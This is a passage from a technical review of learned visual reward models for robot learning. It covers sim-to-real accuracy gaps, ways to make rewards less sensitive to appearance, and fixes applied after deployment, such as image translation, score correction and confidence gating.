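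These measures can apply to reward models if we replace the policies with reward models and the success rates with each model's accuracy on simulated and real images. Across the 12 models in the RoboPulse table, the correlation between simulated and real accuracy is 0.97 and the MMRV is about 0.012. From the correlation alone, Viola's formula guarantees only that the model chosen in simulation is within about 60 points of the best one. The full table shows that the most accurate model in simulation is also the most accurate on real robots on average, which is a good reason to publish whole tables. Separate results for each robot and camera are also needed, because averages can hide a reversal like the one on DROID.

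A proper study would also need the same tasks in simulation and reality, and real failures labelled by humans. If a robot treats every score above a cut-off as success, the false-positive rate at that cut-off matters more than accuracy on neighbouring moments.

### From accurate rewards to working policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate rewards produce better policies. On three simulated tasks, they trained policies with versions of one reward model saved at different stages of its training. The correlation between a version's accuracy and the success of the resulting policies was 0.83. The form of the reward also mattered. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while learned success-or-failure labels did much worse. These experiments all used one simulator, so they support the link between reward accuracy and policy learning but don't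 show whether a reward that is accurate in simulation is also accurate on real cameras.

They then trained policies on a real WidowX arm, with rewards from a person or from one of two models. The table shows success over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
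| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward had the lower error on RoboRewardBench and also trained the better policies. With only two models, the benchmark and policy rankings would match half the time by chance, but the gains are large, and the reward came from real images of scenes that RoboReward had never seen. This is direct evidence that a learned visual reward can work on a real camera. It provides little evidence about whether simulated tests predict real performance, because RoboRewardBench is made of real videos. The real-arm trial of Predicted Reward Fine-tuning started from a reward learned in simulation but was too small to be conclusive.

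Wu and colleagues tested reward models in simulation and with real cameras. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to estimate progress from images, using recordings from 24 sources, 20 of them collections of real robot data. In simulation, an already trained policy succeeded in 55.6 percent of attempts. Further training with the fine-tuned model's rewards raised this to 58.9 percent, while further training with the original Qwen3-VL's rewards lowered it to 54.4 percent. Each figure comes from one training run, and differences this small might not appear in a second run.

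Each model scored the same 60 real-robot attempts per task. The policy was then retrained to imitate the high-scoring attempts, some of which were cut off shortly after their best moment. The table shows success over 60 trials.

| Task | Before | Qwen3-VL scores | Fine-tuned model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
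| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The fine-tuned model helped on all four real tasks, as its result in simulation would suggest. The original Qwen3-VL slightly harmed the policy in simulation but raised average success on the real tasks by 13 points. Its real results varied widely, with serious harm on two tasks and the best result of all on a third. However, the simulation experiment used the rewards online, while the real one used them to select recordings, so the mismatch can't be attributed to the cameras.

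Rankings can change even between simulated studies. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks and included four progress rewards that Wu and colleagues had also compared. The table shows the average success in percent.

| Reward model | Improving a trained policy (Wu and colleagues) | Training from scratch (*RoboStep*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' progress model | 58.9 | 6.5 |
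| *Robometer* | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| RoboReward | 53.4 | 8.1 |
| TOPReward | 51.1 | 4.5 |

The rank correlation between the columns is zero. Some of the gaps are tiny, and a policy trained from scratch visits very different states from one that has already partly learned the task. Still, if the best reward model depends this much on how the policy learns, a comparison in simulation can guide the choice for a real robot only when the training method is the same.

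*RoboStep* uses its vision-language model only to check from images whether the current step is complete, for example whether the gripper holds the cube. Within each step, the reward comes from the simulator's coordinates. The researchers trained policies in simulated copies of four real scenes and then ran them in the real ones, where the policies still got their current step from the vision-language model. Average success was 36.8 percent in simulation and 25.0 percent in reality.

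| Task | Simulated copy | Real scene |
|---|---|---|
| Close a computer | 45.0% | 33.3% |
| Put a Rubik's cube near a cup | 41.0% | 30.0% |
| Put a cube in a cup | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Place a pen in a cup | 25.0% | 13.3% |

Success fell by 11 to 13 points on every task, but here too the order of the tasks stayed the same. Policies that didn't receive the current step did worse than those that did on all four tasks, both in simulation and in the real trials. Zhang, Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in perception, calibration and physics, but don't separate their effects. Wrong decisions about whether a step was complete could have contributed, as could a badly placed camera or inaccurate friction. The dense reward never used a real image, so these trials don't test how well it works on real images.

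A separate simulated experiment tested the effect of deliberate errors in the step checks. When the checker wrongly accepted 30 percent of unfinished steps, success fell from 94.0 to 21.8 percent. When it wrongly rejected 30 percent of finished steps, success was still 66.0 percent, because the robot could try again. Tests of this kind of reward on real cameras should therefore look for false acceptances first.

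### What 50 failed attempts can show

Suppose a developer records 50 independent failed attempts on a real robot and the reward model accepts none of them as success. The true false-positive rate $p$ may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no false positives is $(1-p)^{50}$, and setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx0.058 .$$

At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 6 percent. A single false positive among the 50 failures would raise the limit to about 9 percent. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the developer would need to test 299 failures without a false positive.

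A false-positive rate of 5.8 percent can be too high when real successes are rare. The starting policy in the monkey task succeeded in 5 percent of its trials. In 1,000 such trials, about 50 would succeed and 950 would fail. At that false-positive rate, about 55 of the failures would also earn a reward, so more than half of the rewarded trials would be failures.

A small test is much better for catching a bad reward model than for confirming that one is good. If the true false-positive rate were 20 percent, the chance of seeing no false positives in 50 attempts would be about one in 70,000. An afternoon of testing on the robot is therefore enough to catch a reward model that fails often on the real camera.

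The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Fifty frames of one failed grasp count as little more than one attempt, and fifty separate attempts under the same lamp give a limit for that lamp only. If the developer spreads the attempts over five lighting conditions and none of them reliably causes false positives, up to 45 percent of all lighting conditions could still do so at 95 percent confidence, since $1-0.05^{1/5}\approx0.45$. For errors that depend on light, ten attempts in each of 20 conditions are far more informative than 200 attempts in one.

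Training also changes the conditions, because the policy moves towards states that the reward model overrates. The false-positive rate measured on the starting policy's failures can be far lower than the rate on later failures, so the developer has to measure it again on attempts from the trained policy.

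## Which changes in training make rewards less sensitive to appearance?

Suppose a reward model sees the same cup on the same shelf under twenty different lamps during training, always with the same correct reward. If it learns by minimising squared error, its average error for that state $s$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\psi\big[(r(\psi(s))-R(s))^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_\psi[r(\psi(s))]-R(s)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}_\psi[r(\psi(s))],$$

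where the observation map $\psi$ varies at random over the appearances in the training data. The variance measures how much the reward changes with appearance alone. Training therefore reduces that change, and nobody has to list the features the network should ignore. The effect covers only appearances that occur in the data, and rare ones count for little. It also depends on the correct reward being the same in all of them.

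Training on varied appearances, from either more real video or altered images, can make rewards less sensitive to appearance. Other methods limit what information can pass from the image to the reward.

### More kinds of real video

The Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator, a reward model from 2021, learned to predict whether two videos show the same task. Its training data combined a small amount of robot video with many videos of people doing different tasks in different places. Videos of two people closing drawers in different houses have little in common except the action, so background details such as wallpaper are poor clues that the tasks match. The model could also score behaviour in environments that were not in its training data.

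Later reward models use the same idea with more data. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew et al., 2025) trained a progress model on first-person videos of people in kitchens, then used it to train real robots from a few demonstrations, even when half of the demonstrations had failed.

The largest test of broader data is *Robometer*. Liang and colleagues, who built it, chose its million trajectories for variety of viewpoints, scenes and robots. The collection includes videos of people, simulated tasks and failed attempts as well as robot demonstrations. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

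$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{comparison}}+L_{\text{success}}.$$

For the progress loss, the model assigns a probability to each of ten levels between 0 and 1, and its score is the probability-weighted average of those levels. The comparison loss penalises the model for picking the worse of two videos, and the success loss penalises it for misjudging whether the task is done. Every training video has eight frames, so the model can't use length to tell which attempt was better. In some pairs, the two videos show different tasks but the model receives the instruction for only one of them. The video of the other task has a progress target of zero throughout.

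Training on comparisons between successes and failures may reduce a reward model's sensitivity to appearance in a way that progress labels don't. If a success and a failure come from the same room, the model can't use the room's lighting to tell them apart.

Liang and colleagues tested *Robometer* on 976 new videos from three institutions. The videos show six kinds of body, including human hands, from many camera angles. Three of these kinds were not in the training data. The table gives the rank correlation (a version of Kendall's tau) between the models' final rewards and the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

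| Model | Training data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | its own | 0.47 |
| *Robometer* | RoboReward's | 0.55 |
| *Robometer* | full million | 0.64 |
| *Robometer* | no failed attempts | 0.54 |
| *Robometer*, no comparison loss | no failed attempts | 0.31 |
| Small network in the style of ReWiND | full million | 0.01 |

Training on the full million examples instead of RoboReward's data raised the correlation by 0.09, while adding failed attempts raised it by 0.10 and adding the comparison loss raised it by 0.23. The two data sets differ in their failures as well as their scenes, so visual variety may explain only part of the 0.09. Variety was not enough for the small network, which lacked the pretrained vision-language model inside *Robometer* and ranked attempts no better than chance.

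*Robometer* also works as a reward with a real camera. When its scores served as the reward and its success predictions ended the episodes, a real arm's success rate at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20 to 85 percent in about 45 minutes. With RoboReward, it reached 55 percent. Each percentage comes from 20 trials.

All of these tests change the room, robot, task and camera together, so they can't show how much lighting alone affects *Robometer*'s score. In the more specific camera tests by Tu and colleagues, fine-tuning on many cameras reduced *Robometer*'s errors.

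Broad training also makes later adaptation easier. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned *Robometer* on 11,000 simulated and real trajectories from 53 scenes, which raised its rank correlation on that data set from 0.44 to 0.80. The vision-language model that *Robometer* was trained from reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning.

### Randomised scenes and altered images

Varying a scene's appearance costs much less in simulation than in real filming. Domain randomisation draws a new $\psi$ at random for each scene, which changes the textures, lights and cameras. *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulator for training policies, moves each camera by up to 2 cm along each axis and turns it by up to 5 degrees. It also varies brightness, contrast and exposure, because the lighting in its scenes is fixed. These ranges of movement would cover a camera on a loose bracket, but not the 8-degree turn that changed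 every reward in the DiTaR tests.

While training a reward model, Krack and colleagues randomly varied the position of the camera on the gripper and picked the other view at random from several alternatives. Their accuracy figures don't show how much this helped.

With real video, researchers can alter the recorded images instead. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), a study of policies, uses random crops by default and compares them with random colour changes. It makes the colour changes with a function from the PyTorch software library, with brightness, contrast, saturation and hue all set to 0.2. At this setting, the function multiplies brightness by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and shifts hue by up to 72 degrees around the colour wheel, enough to turn a red cube yellow.

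An image overlay blends a random photograph $I'$ into the training image $I$:

$$\tilde I=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda I'.$$

When a faint street or forest is overlaid on the training images, the network has to find the robot behind it. This teaches the network to cope with stray edges and low contrast, but an overlay can't imitate a moved camera or a shadow that follows the arm. Overlays also left much of the problem unsolved in the pole-balancing test in Predicted Reward Fine-tuning.

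*GreenWAM* (2026) tested changes to a scene one at a time. New background textures lowered a policy's success by 12 percent, and a table 3 cm higher or lower lowered it by 8 percent. New lighting and extra objects each changed it by less than 1 percent. Replacing the backgrounds in the training images raised success in randomised scenes by 13.1 percent without lowering it in the original scene. This editing could not teach the policy to reach for a higher table, because the edited images kept the recorded movements.

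Training a reward model on recoloured copies of a successful grasp may make its rewards steadier under new lighting, but the model may still reward failed grasps because the copies include no examples of them. Digital edits can also differ too much from the changes a real camera produces. In the ImageNet-ES tests, augmentation helped a classifier handle digital distortions but not real changes in exposure.

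### Photorealistic video from simulated scenes

Random textures often look nothing like a real room, so *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) used a video generator to repaint simulated recordings. The generator, trained on about 130,000 clips of real robots, receives a depth video, which gives the distance to every surface, an image of the moving robot arm, and a text description of the materials, light and background. Because the depth video fixes where everything is, the simulator's record of the robot's movements still fits the new images.

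Policies were trained on plain simulator images, on images with random textures and lighting, or on generated video, and then tested on real robots. These tests involved no reward model. The table shows success rates in percent, with ten trials per task.

| Test | Plain simulation | Randomised | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pick-and-place tasks, no clutter | 48 | 70 | 80 |
| Same four tasks, with clutter | 20 | 33 | 68 |
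| Opening a fridge and a drawer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| All eight tasks | 10 | 20 | 71 |

The eight-task average includes cluttered versions of the four pick-and-place tasks. Without clutter, randomisation did nearly as well as generated video, and the ten-point gap could easily be chance with so few trials. The gap is much larger with clutter, but the generator had added objects to the training videos for these tasks, while the other two methods trained without clutter. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the added objects, and the gap would probably shrink if the randomised scenes contained them too.

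The opening tasks are better evidence that realism helps. The fridge and drawer handles look much like the surfaces around them, and policies trained on random textures never succeeded. The quality of the generated video also mattered. With video from Cosmos, a general-purpose generator, the success rate was only 30 percent on the drawer and zero on the fridge.

Huang and colleagues also tested visual variety while keeping the movements fixed. They used half of the simulated recordings and varied the number of videos made from each. On the opening tasks, success was 0 percent with one video per recording, 45 percent with an average of 1.5, and 65 percent with two. On pick-and-place, success rose from 48 to 58 percent with two videos per recording and did not improve further with three.

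The same technique could produce training images for a reward model, with correct rewards from the simulator. It should suit tasks that depend on position, such as opening a drawer, because the depth video shows whether the drawer is open. It would not suit wiping a table, because a wet table and a dry one have the same depth. The generator might produce either, and the simulator's reward would then be wrong for some images.

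### Hiding parts of the image

A network that always sees the same tabletop can come to depend on it. If random parts of the training images are missing, the network has to manage with whatever remains. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*, studied this for policies that also learn to predict future video. They replace an image $o$ by

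$$T(o)=m\odot o+(1-m)\odot c,$$

where $m$ is 1 in the visible places and 0 in the hidden ones, $c$ is the replacement colour or texture, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Half of the training samples stay untouched. In the rest, the share of the image to hide is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy still has to predict the correct action and the complete future video, and at test time it sees normal images.

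The shape of the image regions hidden during training made a large difference. On 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar backgrounds, the success rate was 7.6 percent with ordinary training and 27.4 percent when training hid one random rectangle. Hiding regions shaped like natural objects and irregular patterns raised it to 53.4 percent when applied to one camera at a time and 58.1 percent when applied to all three. The three-camera version also raised success with the original background slightly, from 74.9 to 80.2 percent.

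On a benchmark whose training backgrounds already varied, hiding parts of images produced a smaller but still substantial gain, from 53.9 to 73.3 percent. Hiding parts of images can therefore improve on domain randomisation alone.

The researchers then tested the three-camera version on a real two-armed robot. Each figure is the success rate in percent over 150 trials, 30 for each of five tasks.

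| Scene | Ordinary training | Partly hidden images |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7 | 78.0 |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3 | 65.3 |
| Low light | 10.0 | 72.7 |
| Extra objects | 49.3 | 56.0 |
| Average of the four changes | 15.3 | 68.0 |

The gains on both tabletops and in low light were each more than 60 points, far too large to be explained by chance in the trials. However, each policy came from a single training run, so a second run might give somewhat different numbers. Adding extra objects to the scene left only a small gain, and performance on one of the five tasks fell.

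Ding and colleagues also ran a paired test, re-rendering 100 simulated states with different table and wall textures and measuring how much the policy's planned actions changed. Across 13 training methods, policies whose actions changed less succeeded more often on unfamiliar backgrounds (correlation −0.97). Nobody has shown that the test also predicts how well a reward model handles new backgrounds, but it would be just as easy to run on one.

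Hiding parts of training images could cause a problem for learning rewards that it doesn't cause for learning actions. If a patch covers the shelf, the label still depends on whether the cup is there, so the network can minimise its error only by guessing from the surroundings. It could then learn to predict a high reward whenever the arm is near the shelf. Hiding regions in one camera's images at a time would usually leave the evidence visible in another's, and this gave most of the benefit of hiding regions when training policies.

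### Separating the task from the rest

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* builds a reward model, DiTaR, whose input has most of the irrelevant appearance removed. The method uses the written instruction to determine what is relevant.

1. A frozen video encoder turns a five-frame clip into two sets of numbers, $V_0$ for the start and $V_1$ for what follows.
2. A new encoder compresses the clip into a small code $z_{\text{irr}}$. A decoder reconstructs $V_1$ from $V_0$, this code and the instruction. The instruction already gives the task, so the small code has most to gain by storing everything else, such as the light and the background.
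3. Training freezes this encoder and the decoder, and takes the instruction away from the decoder.
4. Another encoder produces a code $z_{\text{rel}}$ to fill the gap. The decoder can reconstruct $V_1$ well only if $z_{\text{rel}}$ supplies what the instruction used to supply.
5. A further network learns to predict $z_{\text{rel}}$ from the preceding frames and the instruction.

In both encoder stages, a penalty limits how much information the code can carry. The reward then comes from the prediction error $\epsilon_t$ of the last network:

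$$\phi_t=\exp(-\epsilon_t),\qquad r_t=\phi_t-\phi_{t-4}.$$

The reward is positive when the prediction error has fallen over the last four steps.

The separation isn't guaranteed. The instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" doesn't mention the lamp, but it also doesn't mention where the cup is, so $z_{\text{irr}}$ may encode some information that matters. The encoder for $z_{\text{rel}}$ also takes the whole clip as input, and only the penalty discourages it from encoding the lighting too.

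The researchers trained policies in simulation with each learned reward plus a sparse reward from the simulator and an exploration bonus. The table shows final success rates, in percent, on 12 MetaWorld tasks and four ManiSkill tasks.

| Learned reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
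| DiTaR with a plain encoder | 67.2 | not reported |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

On ManiSkill, all three rival rewards made the policies worse than using no learned reward. DiTaR improved the policies on both benchmarks and gave the best ones in the real-robot experiment described earlier.

The plain encoder compresses the same video without the instruction or the two stages. The researchers retrained the prediction network on its output and left the reward formula unchanged. Success on MetaWorld fell from 94.3 to 67.2 percent, about the level of ReWiND, so the two-stage encoder matters for learning.

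It may also explain DiTaR's steadiness under new light and cameras, but this is less clear because the published lighting and camera tests don't include the plain encoder. Part of that steadiness could come from the subtraction in the reward. As with potential-based shaping, a lamp that lowered every $\phi$ by the same amount would leave the total reward unchanged. Running the paired tests on both encoders would settle the question without training any policies.

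### Masks and outlines

A more drastic way to remove appearance is to replace the picture with a mask, an image that shows each object of interest as a flat patch of one fixed colour. A mask keeps each object's outline, position and identity but discards its texture, shading and real colour, along with the background.

In *Mask World Model*, Lou, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict future masks from camera images, then trained a policy on the network's internal features. Separate software drew the masks for the training videos. The finished policy needs only camera images. The table compares its success rate on a real robot, in percent over 80 trials, with the rates of two policies that don't use masks.

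| Scene | Mask World Model | π0 | GE-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 67.5 | 38.8 | 23.8 |
| New tablecloth | 27.5 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| New light level | 56.3 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| New object colours | 42.5 | 26.3 | 15.0 |

The mask-based policy was best in every row, but it was also much better in the original scene. With new object colours, it kept 63 percent of its original success rate, the same as GE-ACT, which learns by predicting ordinary video, and slightly less than π0's 68 percent. With a new tablecloth, it kept 41 percent, compared with 16 percent for GE-ACT. The masks therefore seem to have made the policy better overall and less dependent on the background, with little sign of extra protection against changed object colours.

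Training on stylised pictures, as with Stylized-ImageNet, also pushes a network towards outlines, but in the classifier tests the variety of styles mattered more. There appears to be no comparable test of masks or stylised pictures on a reward model. Masks are also risky for a reward because a dirty plate and a clean one have the same mask.

### When appearance is the task

Every method above can remove information that the reward needs. Suppose a robot has to toast bread until it is brown, and the bread reflects 60 percent of the light at first and 30 percent when it is done. Untoasted bread under half the light has exactly the same brightness on camera as toasted bread under full light. A reward model that sees only the bread and ignores twofold changes in brightness can't distinguish toasted bread from untoasted bread.

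As with the closed drawer, a model that can't distinguish the two states must give them the same reward, which can't be right for both. If one is a success and the other a failure, and they are equally common, predicting 0.5 for both minimizes the expected squared error.

The surroundings can help a model tell whether bread looks darker because it has toasted or because the light is dimmer. Halving the light also halves the brightness of a white plate beside the bread, but toasting the bread doesn't change the plate. A model that compares the two can therefore measure browning under different lighting. Tight crops, masks and replaced backgrounds can all remove the plate, so a method that makes a cup-and-shelf reward more reliable may make a toasting reward unusable.

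Colour changes during training have a similar drawback. With the hue setting of 0.2, a video of a robot picking up a red cube will sometimes show a yellow cube but still be labelled a success for "pick up the red cube". The more often this happens, the less the cube's colour helps the model predict the label.

The available measurements of how much removing colour and texture hurts performance are for policies, not learned rewards. Huang and colleagues trained some policies on depth alone, which removes both. These policies succeeded 30 percent of the time at picking the green marker out of three, compared with 70 percent for policies trained on generated colour video. A robot that always picked up a marker but couldn't see colour would choose the green one a third of the time. On four other pick-and-place tasks, the success rates were 25 percent with depth and 68 percent with colour video,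 and on picking up a radio they were 10 and 70 percent. Missing colour is unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially for the radio, because the real robots had to estimate depth from camera images and those estimates contain errors.

Hiding parts of an image during training seems to preserve colour much better, since the visible parts keep their true colours. In one of Ding and colleagues' simulated tasks, the policy had to put blocks in order of colour. Hiding regions in all camera views raised success on unfamiliar backgrounds from 0 to 20 out of 30 attempts. On a similar task that required ordering blocks by size, success rose only from 0 to 2. So the training made the policy less sensitive to the colour of the table while still letting it use the colour of the blocks.

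*ReShoot* (2026) trains policies on recorded demonstrations re-rendered with new appearances. Its design is useful for measuring both sides of the trade-off. In one experiment with real robots, the policy must choose an object by its colour with a distractor object present. In another, the colour of the objects changes but is irrelevant to the task.

Researchers could test a reward model by recolouring a red cube in a recorded video. The reward for "pick up the cube" should stay the same, and the reward for "pick up the red cube" should fall. If a new training method makes the first reward steadier but also stops the second from falling, the model has become less sensitive to colour even when the task depends on it.

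One way to keep an edited image from conflicting with its instruction is to change both together. If an edit turns the red cube yellow, the video becomes a success for "pick up the yellow cube". With "pick up the red cube", it becomes a wrong-task example with a progress target of zero, like the mismatched pairs in *Robometer*'s training. For toasting or wiping, the edits should change the light across the whole frame, including the plate, and make no other change to the bread or the table surface.

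## What can be done once the robot is deployed?

Users often can't retrain a finished reward model when it scores images from a new room incorrectly. They can still change the images before scoring, correct the scores afterwards, withhold doubtful rewards, and keep comparing the rewards with other evidence.

### Translating real images into simulated ones

A translator is a network $T$ that converts a real camera image to the simulator's style. The robot then learns from $r(T(\psi_{\text{real}}(s)))$ instead of $r(\psi_{\text{real}}(s))$. With a perfect translator, $T(\psi_{\text{real}}(s))$ would equal $\psi_{\text{sim}}(s)$ and the appearance error $\Delta(s)$ would be zero.

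In *VR-Goggles for Robots*, Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to policies, translating real camera images into simulated ones. They trained a policy in simulation to drive to a chair, then ran it on a wheeled robot in a real office. Each new environment typically requires about 2,000 real images, which don't need to be paired with simulated ones. The translator builds on CycleGAN, which trains one network to turn real images into simulated ones and another to turn them back. Each network is trained against a discriminator, which learns to tell translated images from genuine ones, and a penalty discourages differences between the original image and the one translated there and back. VR-Goggles adds a second penalty to make the output shift by the same amount as the input when the input shifts by a few pixels. Without it, tiny movements can make the translated video flicker.

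The robot never reached the chair without image translation. It succeeded in 60 percent of runs with plain CycleGAN and in all of them with VR-Goggles. With plain CycleGAN, it sometimes ignored a chair in full view because the translated frames were inconsistent from one to the next. This flicker would also harm a learned reward, which could jump while the state barely changed.

In a driving simulator, a policy trained in three kinds of weather completed none of the navigation routes in heavy rain. With VR-Goggles translating the camera images, it completed 61 percent, so translation can help where some variety in training was not enough.

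### XIPER

Yang and colleagues applied translation to rewards in XIPER, the VIPER-related method mentioned earlier. It needs expert videos with one appearance and lets an agent with a different appearance learn from them.

1. The researchers record 50 episodes of random actions for each task in both appearances.
2. A translator $T_\phi$ learns from these recordings to redraw the agent's frames in the expert's appearance. It has to produce images that a critic network can't distinguish from genuine ones, and it pays a cost for the changes it makes. No frame in one set needs a partner in the other.
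3. A video model $p_\theta$ learns from the expert videos, as in VIPER.
4. Training freezes both networks. The agent's recent frames pass through the translator, and the reward is the log-probability of the newest one:

$$r_t=\ln p_\theta\big(T_\phi(o_t)\mid T_\phi(o_{t-k:t-1})\big),$$

where $o_t$ is the agent's frame at time $t$ and $k$ is 16. The agent also gets a bonus for exploring. Its policy receives the original frames, so the translator affects only the reward.

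Averaged over three training runs, XIPER beat VIPER and two other methods on most of the simulated tasks. Eight of the tasks had a recoloured agent and three had a thicker one. VIPER did reasonably well on the recoloured agents without a translator, so a video-prediction reward can still work after a simple colour change. Its performance collapsed on the thicker agents, where the physics had also changed.

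The researchers then deliberately made the translator worse. They measured its quality by FID, a distance between two collections of images that is smaller when they look more alike. Poor translators ruined performance on every task tested. Middling ones did as well as the best on some walking and running tasks, but balancing a pole on a cart failed completely after a modest loss of quality. Balancing depends on small differences in the pole's angle, which a slightly inaccurate translated image can erase.

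FID can't reliably detect this kind of error because it compares collections of images, not individual pairs. A translator that drew every pole at some other pole's angle could get a perfect FID. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation* (2024), a study of driving tests, found that image-quality measures tuned to the task tracked the effect of translation better than general ones.

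The real-camera test used a Lynx robot arm that had to reach a target. XIPER's translator learned from random real and simulated footage, and its video model learned only from simulated experts. Even so, XIPER's reward rose and fell with the true reward on random real episodes, which is encouraging. But the researchers reported this result only as a plot, with no numerical error, and did not train a policy on the reward. A policy trained on it might reach states that the translator renders incorrectly.

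### When the translator removes the failure

The Lynx translator also removed cables and other hardware that the simulator doesn't draw. That is useful if the cables don't matter. But the translator could also remove a puddle of spilled coffee, or redraw a dropped cup on the shelf because most of the simulated images show it there. The reward model would then give the wrong reward, even though it scored the translated image correctly.

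Yang and colleagues did not test whether XIPER erases failures. The most direct test I know of is in Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, which trained CycleGANs to turn one type of brain scan into another. Half of the input scans showed tumours, and the researchers varied the share of target images with tumours from 0 to 100 percent. They then translated 300 new scans and had a classifier look for tumours in the results. The classifier found more tumours as that share rose. The translator removed tumours when all the targets were healthy and added them to healthy brains when all the targets had tumours.

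The round-trip penalty doesn't prevent a translator from removing the tumour from a picture, because the translator can encode the missing information in faint patterns that the return network uses to reconstruct the original.

The simulated images that a robot's translator learns to imitate should therefore include failures. XIPER's random footage probably helps, since random actions mostly fail. But in a task like folding a shirt, which random actions almost never complete, the translator could have too few examples of success to imitate.

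Similar errors appear in robotics, though in tests of policies rather than learned rewards. In *RL-CycleGAN*, Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020) translated simulated images into realistic ones to train robots to grasp. An ordinary image generator deleted objects, added others and blurred the gripper's position. CycleGAN made these errors less often. Policies trained on the ordinary generator's images grasped successfully in 29 percent of real attempts, compared with 61 percent for CycleGAN.

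Their remedy uses the value $Q(x,a)$, a network's estimate of the total future reward for action $a$ in image $x$. If $q$, $q'$ and $q''$ are the values for the original image, its translation and the round-trip image, training adds the penalty

$$(q-q')^2+(q-q'')^2+(q'-q'')^2 .$$

The translator is penalized for changing the value network's estimate, so it learns to keep the object that the robot should grasp. Grasping success rose to 70 percent. A reward translator could use the same penalty, but it would preserve only the details that already affect the value network's estimate. Rao and colleagues used 580,000 real grasping episodes in this comparison, far more than someone moving a reward model to a new room usually has.

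*UniLatent* (2026), another study of policies, reports that masking the robot arm can remove the contact between gripper and object from the image. It also reports that a diffusion-based translator sometimes drew arms with distorted or disconnected links.

Models that predict video from planned actions also tend to show success, even when the actions should lead to failure. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the actions so that the task should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. One model, DreamDojo 2B, scored 48.7 out of 100 for showing the failure. After further training on successful runs, it completed far more ordinary tasks but scored only 23.1 on failures. A translator's task is easier because its input image already shows the failure. Still, the result suggests that training on successes alone is a bad idea for any network that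 generates images of the robot's scene.

A simple test could measure how often a reward translator erases real failures. One group of people would label the failures in the original images, and another group would judge only the translated versions. The erasure rate is the share of failures labeled by the first group that the second group does not see.

### Correcting the scores

A cheaper repair leaves the images alone and adjusts the reward. Someone labels a few real images with the correct reward $R_i$, and a program chooses a scale $a$ and an offset $c$ that minimise

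$$\sum_i\big(R_i-a\,r_i-c\big)^2 .$$

Linear rescaling undoes a distortion of the form $kr+b$. Such a distortion is harmless in many tasks, but not when episodes end early or success depends on a fixed cut-off. If the distortion is nonlinear, isotonic regression can fit a curve instead, requiring only that the curve never falls as $r$ rises.

If the error is a constant offset, a few labels are enough to estimate it. For example, if individual rewards scatter around the offset with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 25 independent attempts estimates it to within about 0.08 at 95 percent confidence. Goal-baseline regularisation can remove shifts in a CLIP reward without any labels, but only those that affect the goal and baseline sentences equally.

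Correcting the rewards with a line of positive slope or a rising curve can't fix a wrong order. If the lamp scores higher than the shelf before the correction, it can't score lower afterwards. The table uses the cup example again, in which the real camera halves every reward and adds 0.1, and glare adds another 0.5 under the lamp.

| Final position of the cup | Correct reward | Reward on the real camera | Line fitted without the lamp image | Rising curve fitted to all three |
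|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Near the shelf | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Under the lamp | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If the labelled images don't include the lamp, the line fits both images perfectly but makes the error worse, doubling the lamp's lead over the shelf from 0.1 to 0.2. If they include the lamp, the best rising curve is flat, so the robot gets the same reward everywhere and learns nothing. An unrestricted line would slope downwards and give the highest reward to "near the shelf", which is also wrong.

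The flat curve is at least a warning. Before using any correction, a developer can check whether the rewards rank the frames in the same order as the labels. If they don't, the model needs better images or more training. Separate corrections for daylight and lamplight could fix the order between frames taken in different light, but not the order of frames taken in the same light.

### Withholding doubtful rewards

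A reward model can also give no reward when its confidence is low. *RARM* estimates progress by matching short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration, and uses a confidence gate to withhold the reward when confidence is low.

If $r_j$ is the demonstration clip that best matches the robot's current clip, and $g$ is the network that scores matches, the match counts only if its score reaches a threshold

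$$\delta_j=\max_k g(r_j,r_k)-0.5 .$$

The first term comes from comparing the demonstration with itself, and shows how high a match to that clip can score. Clips with distinctive movements produce higher scores than uneventful ones, so a single threshold for all clips would be too loose for some and too strict for others.

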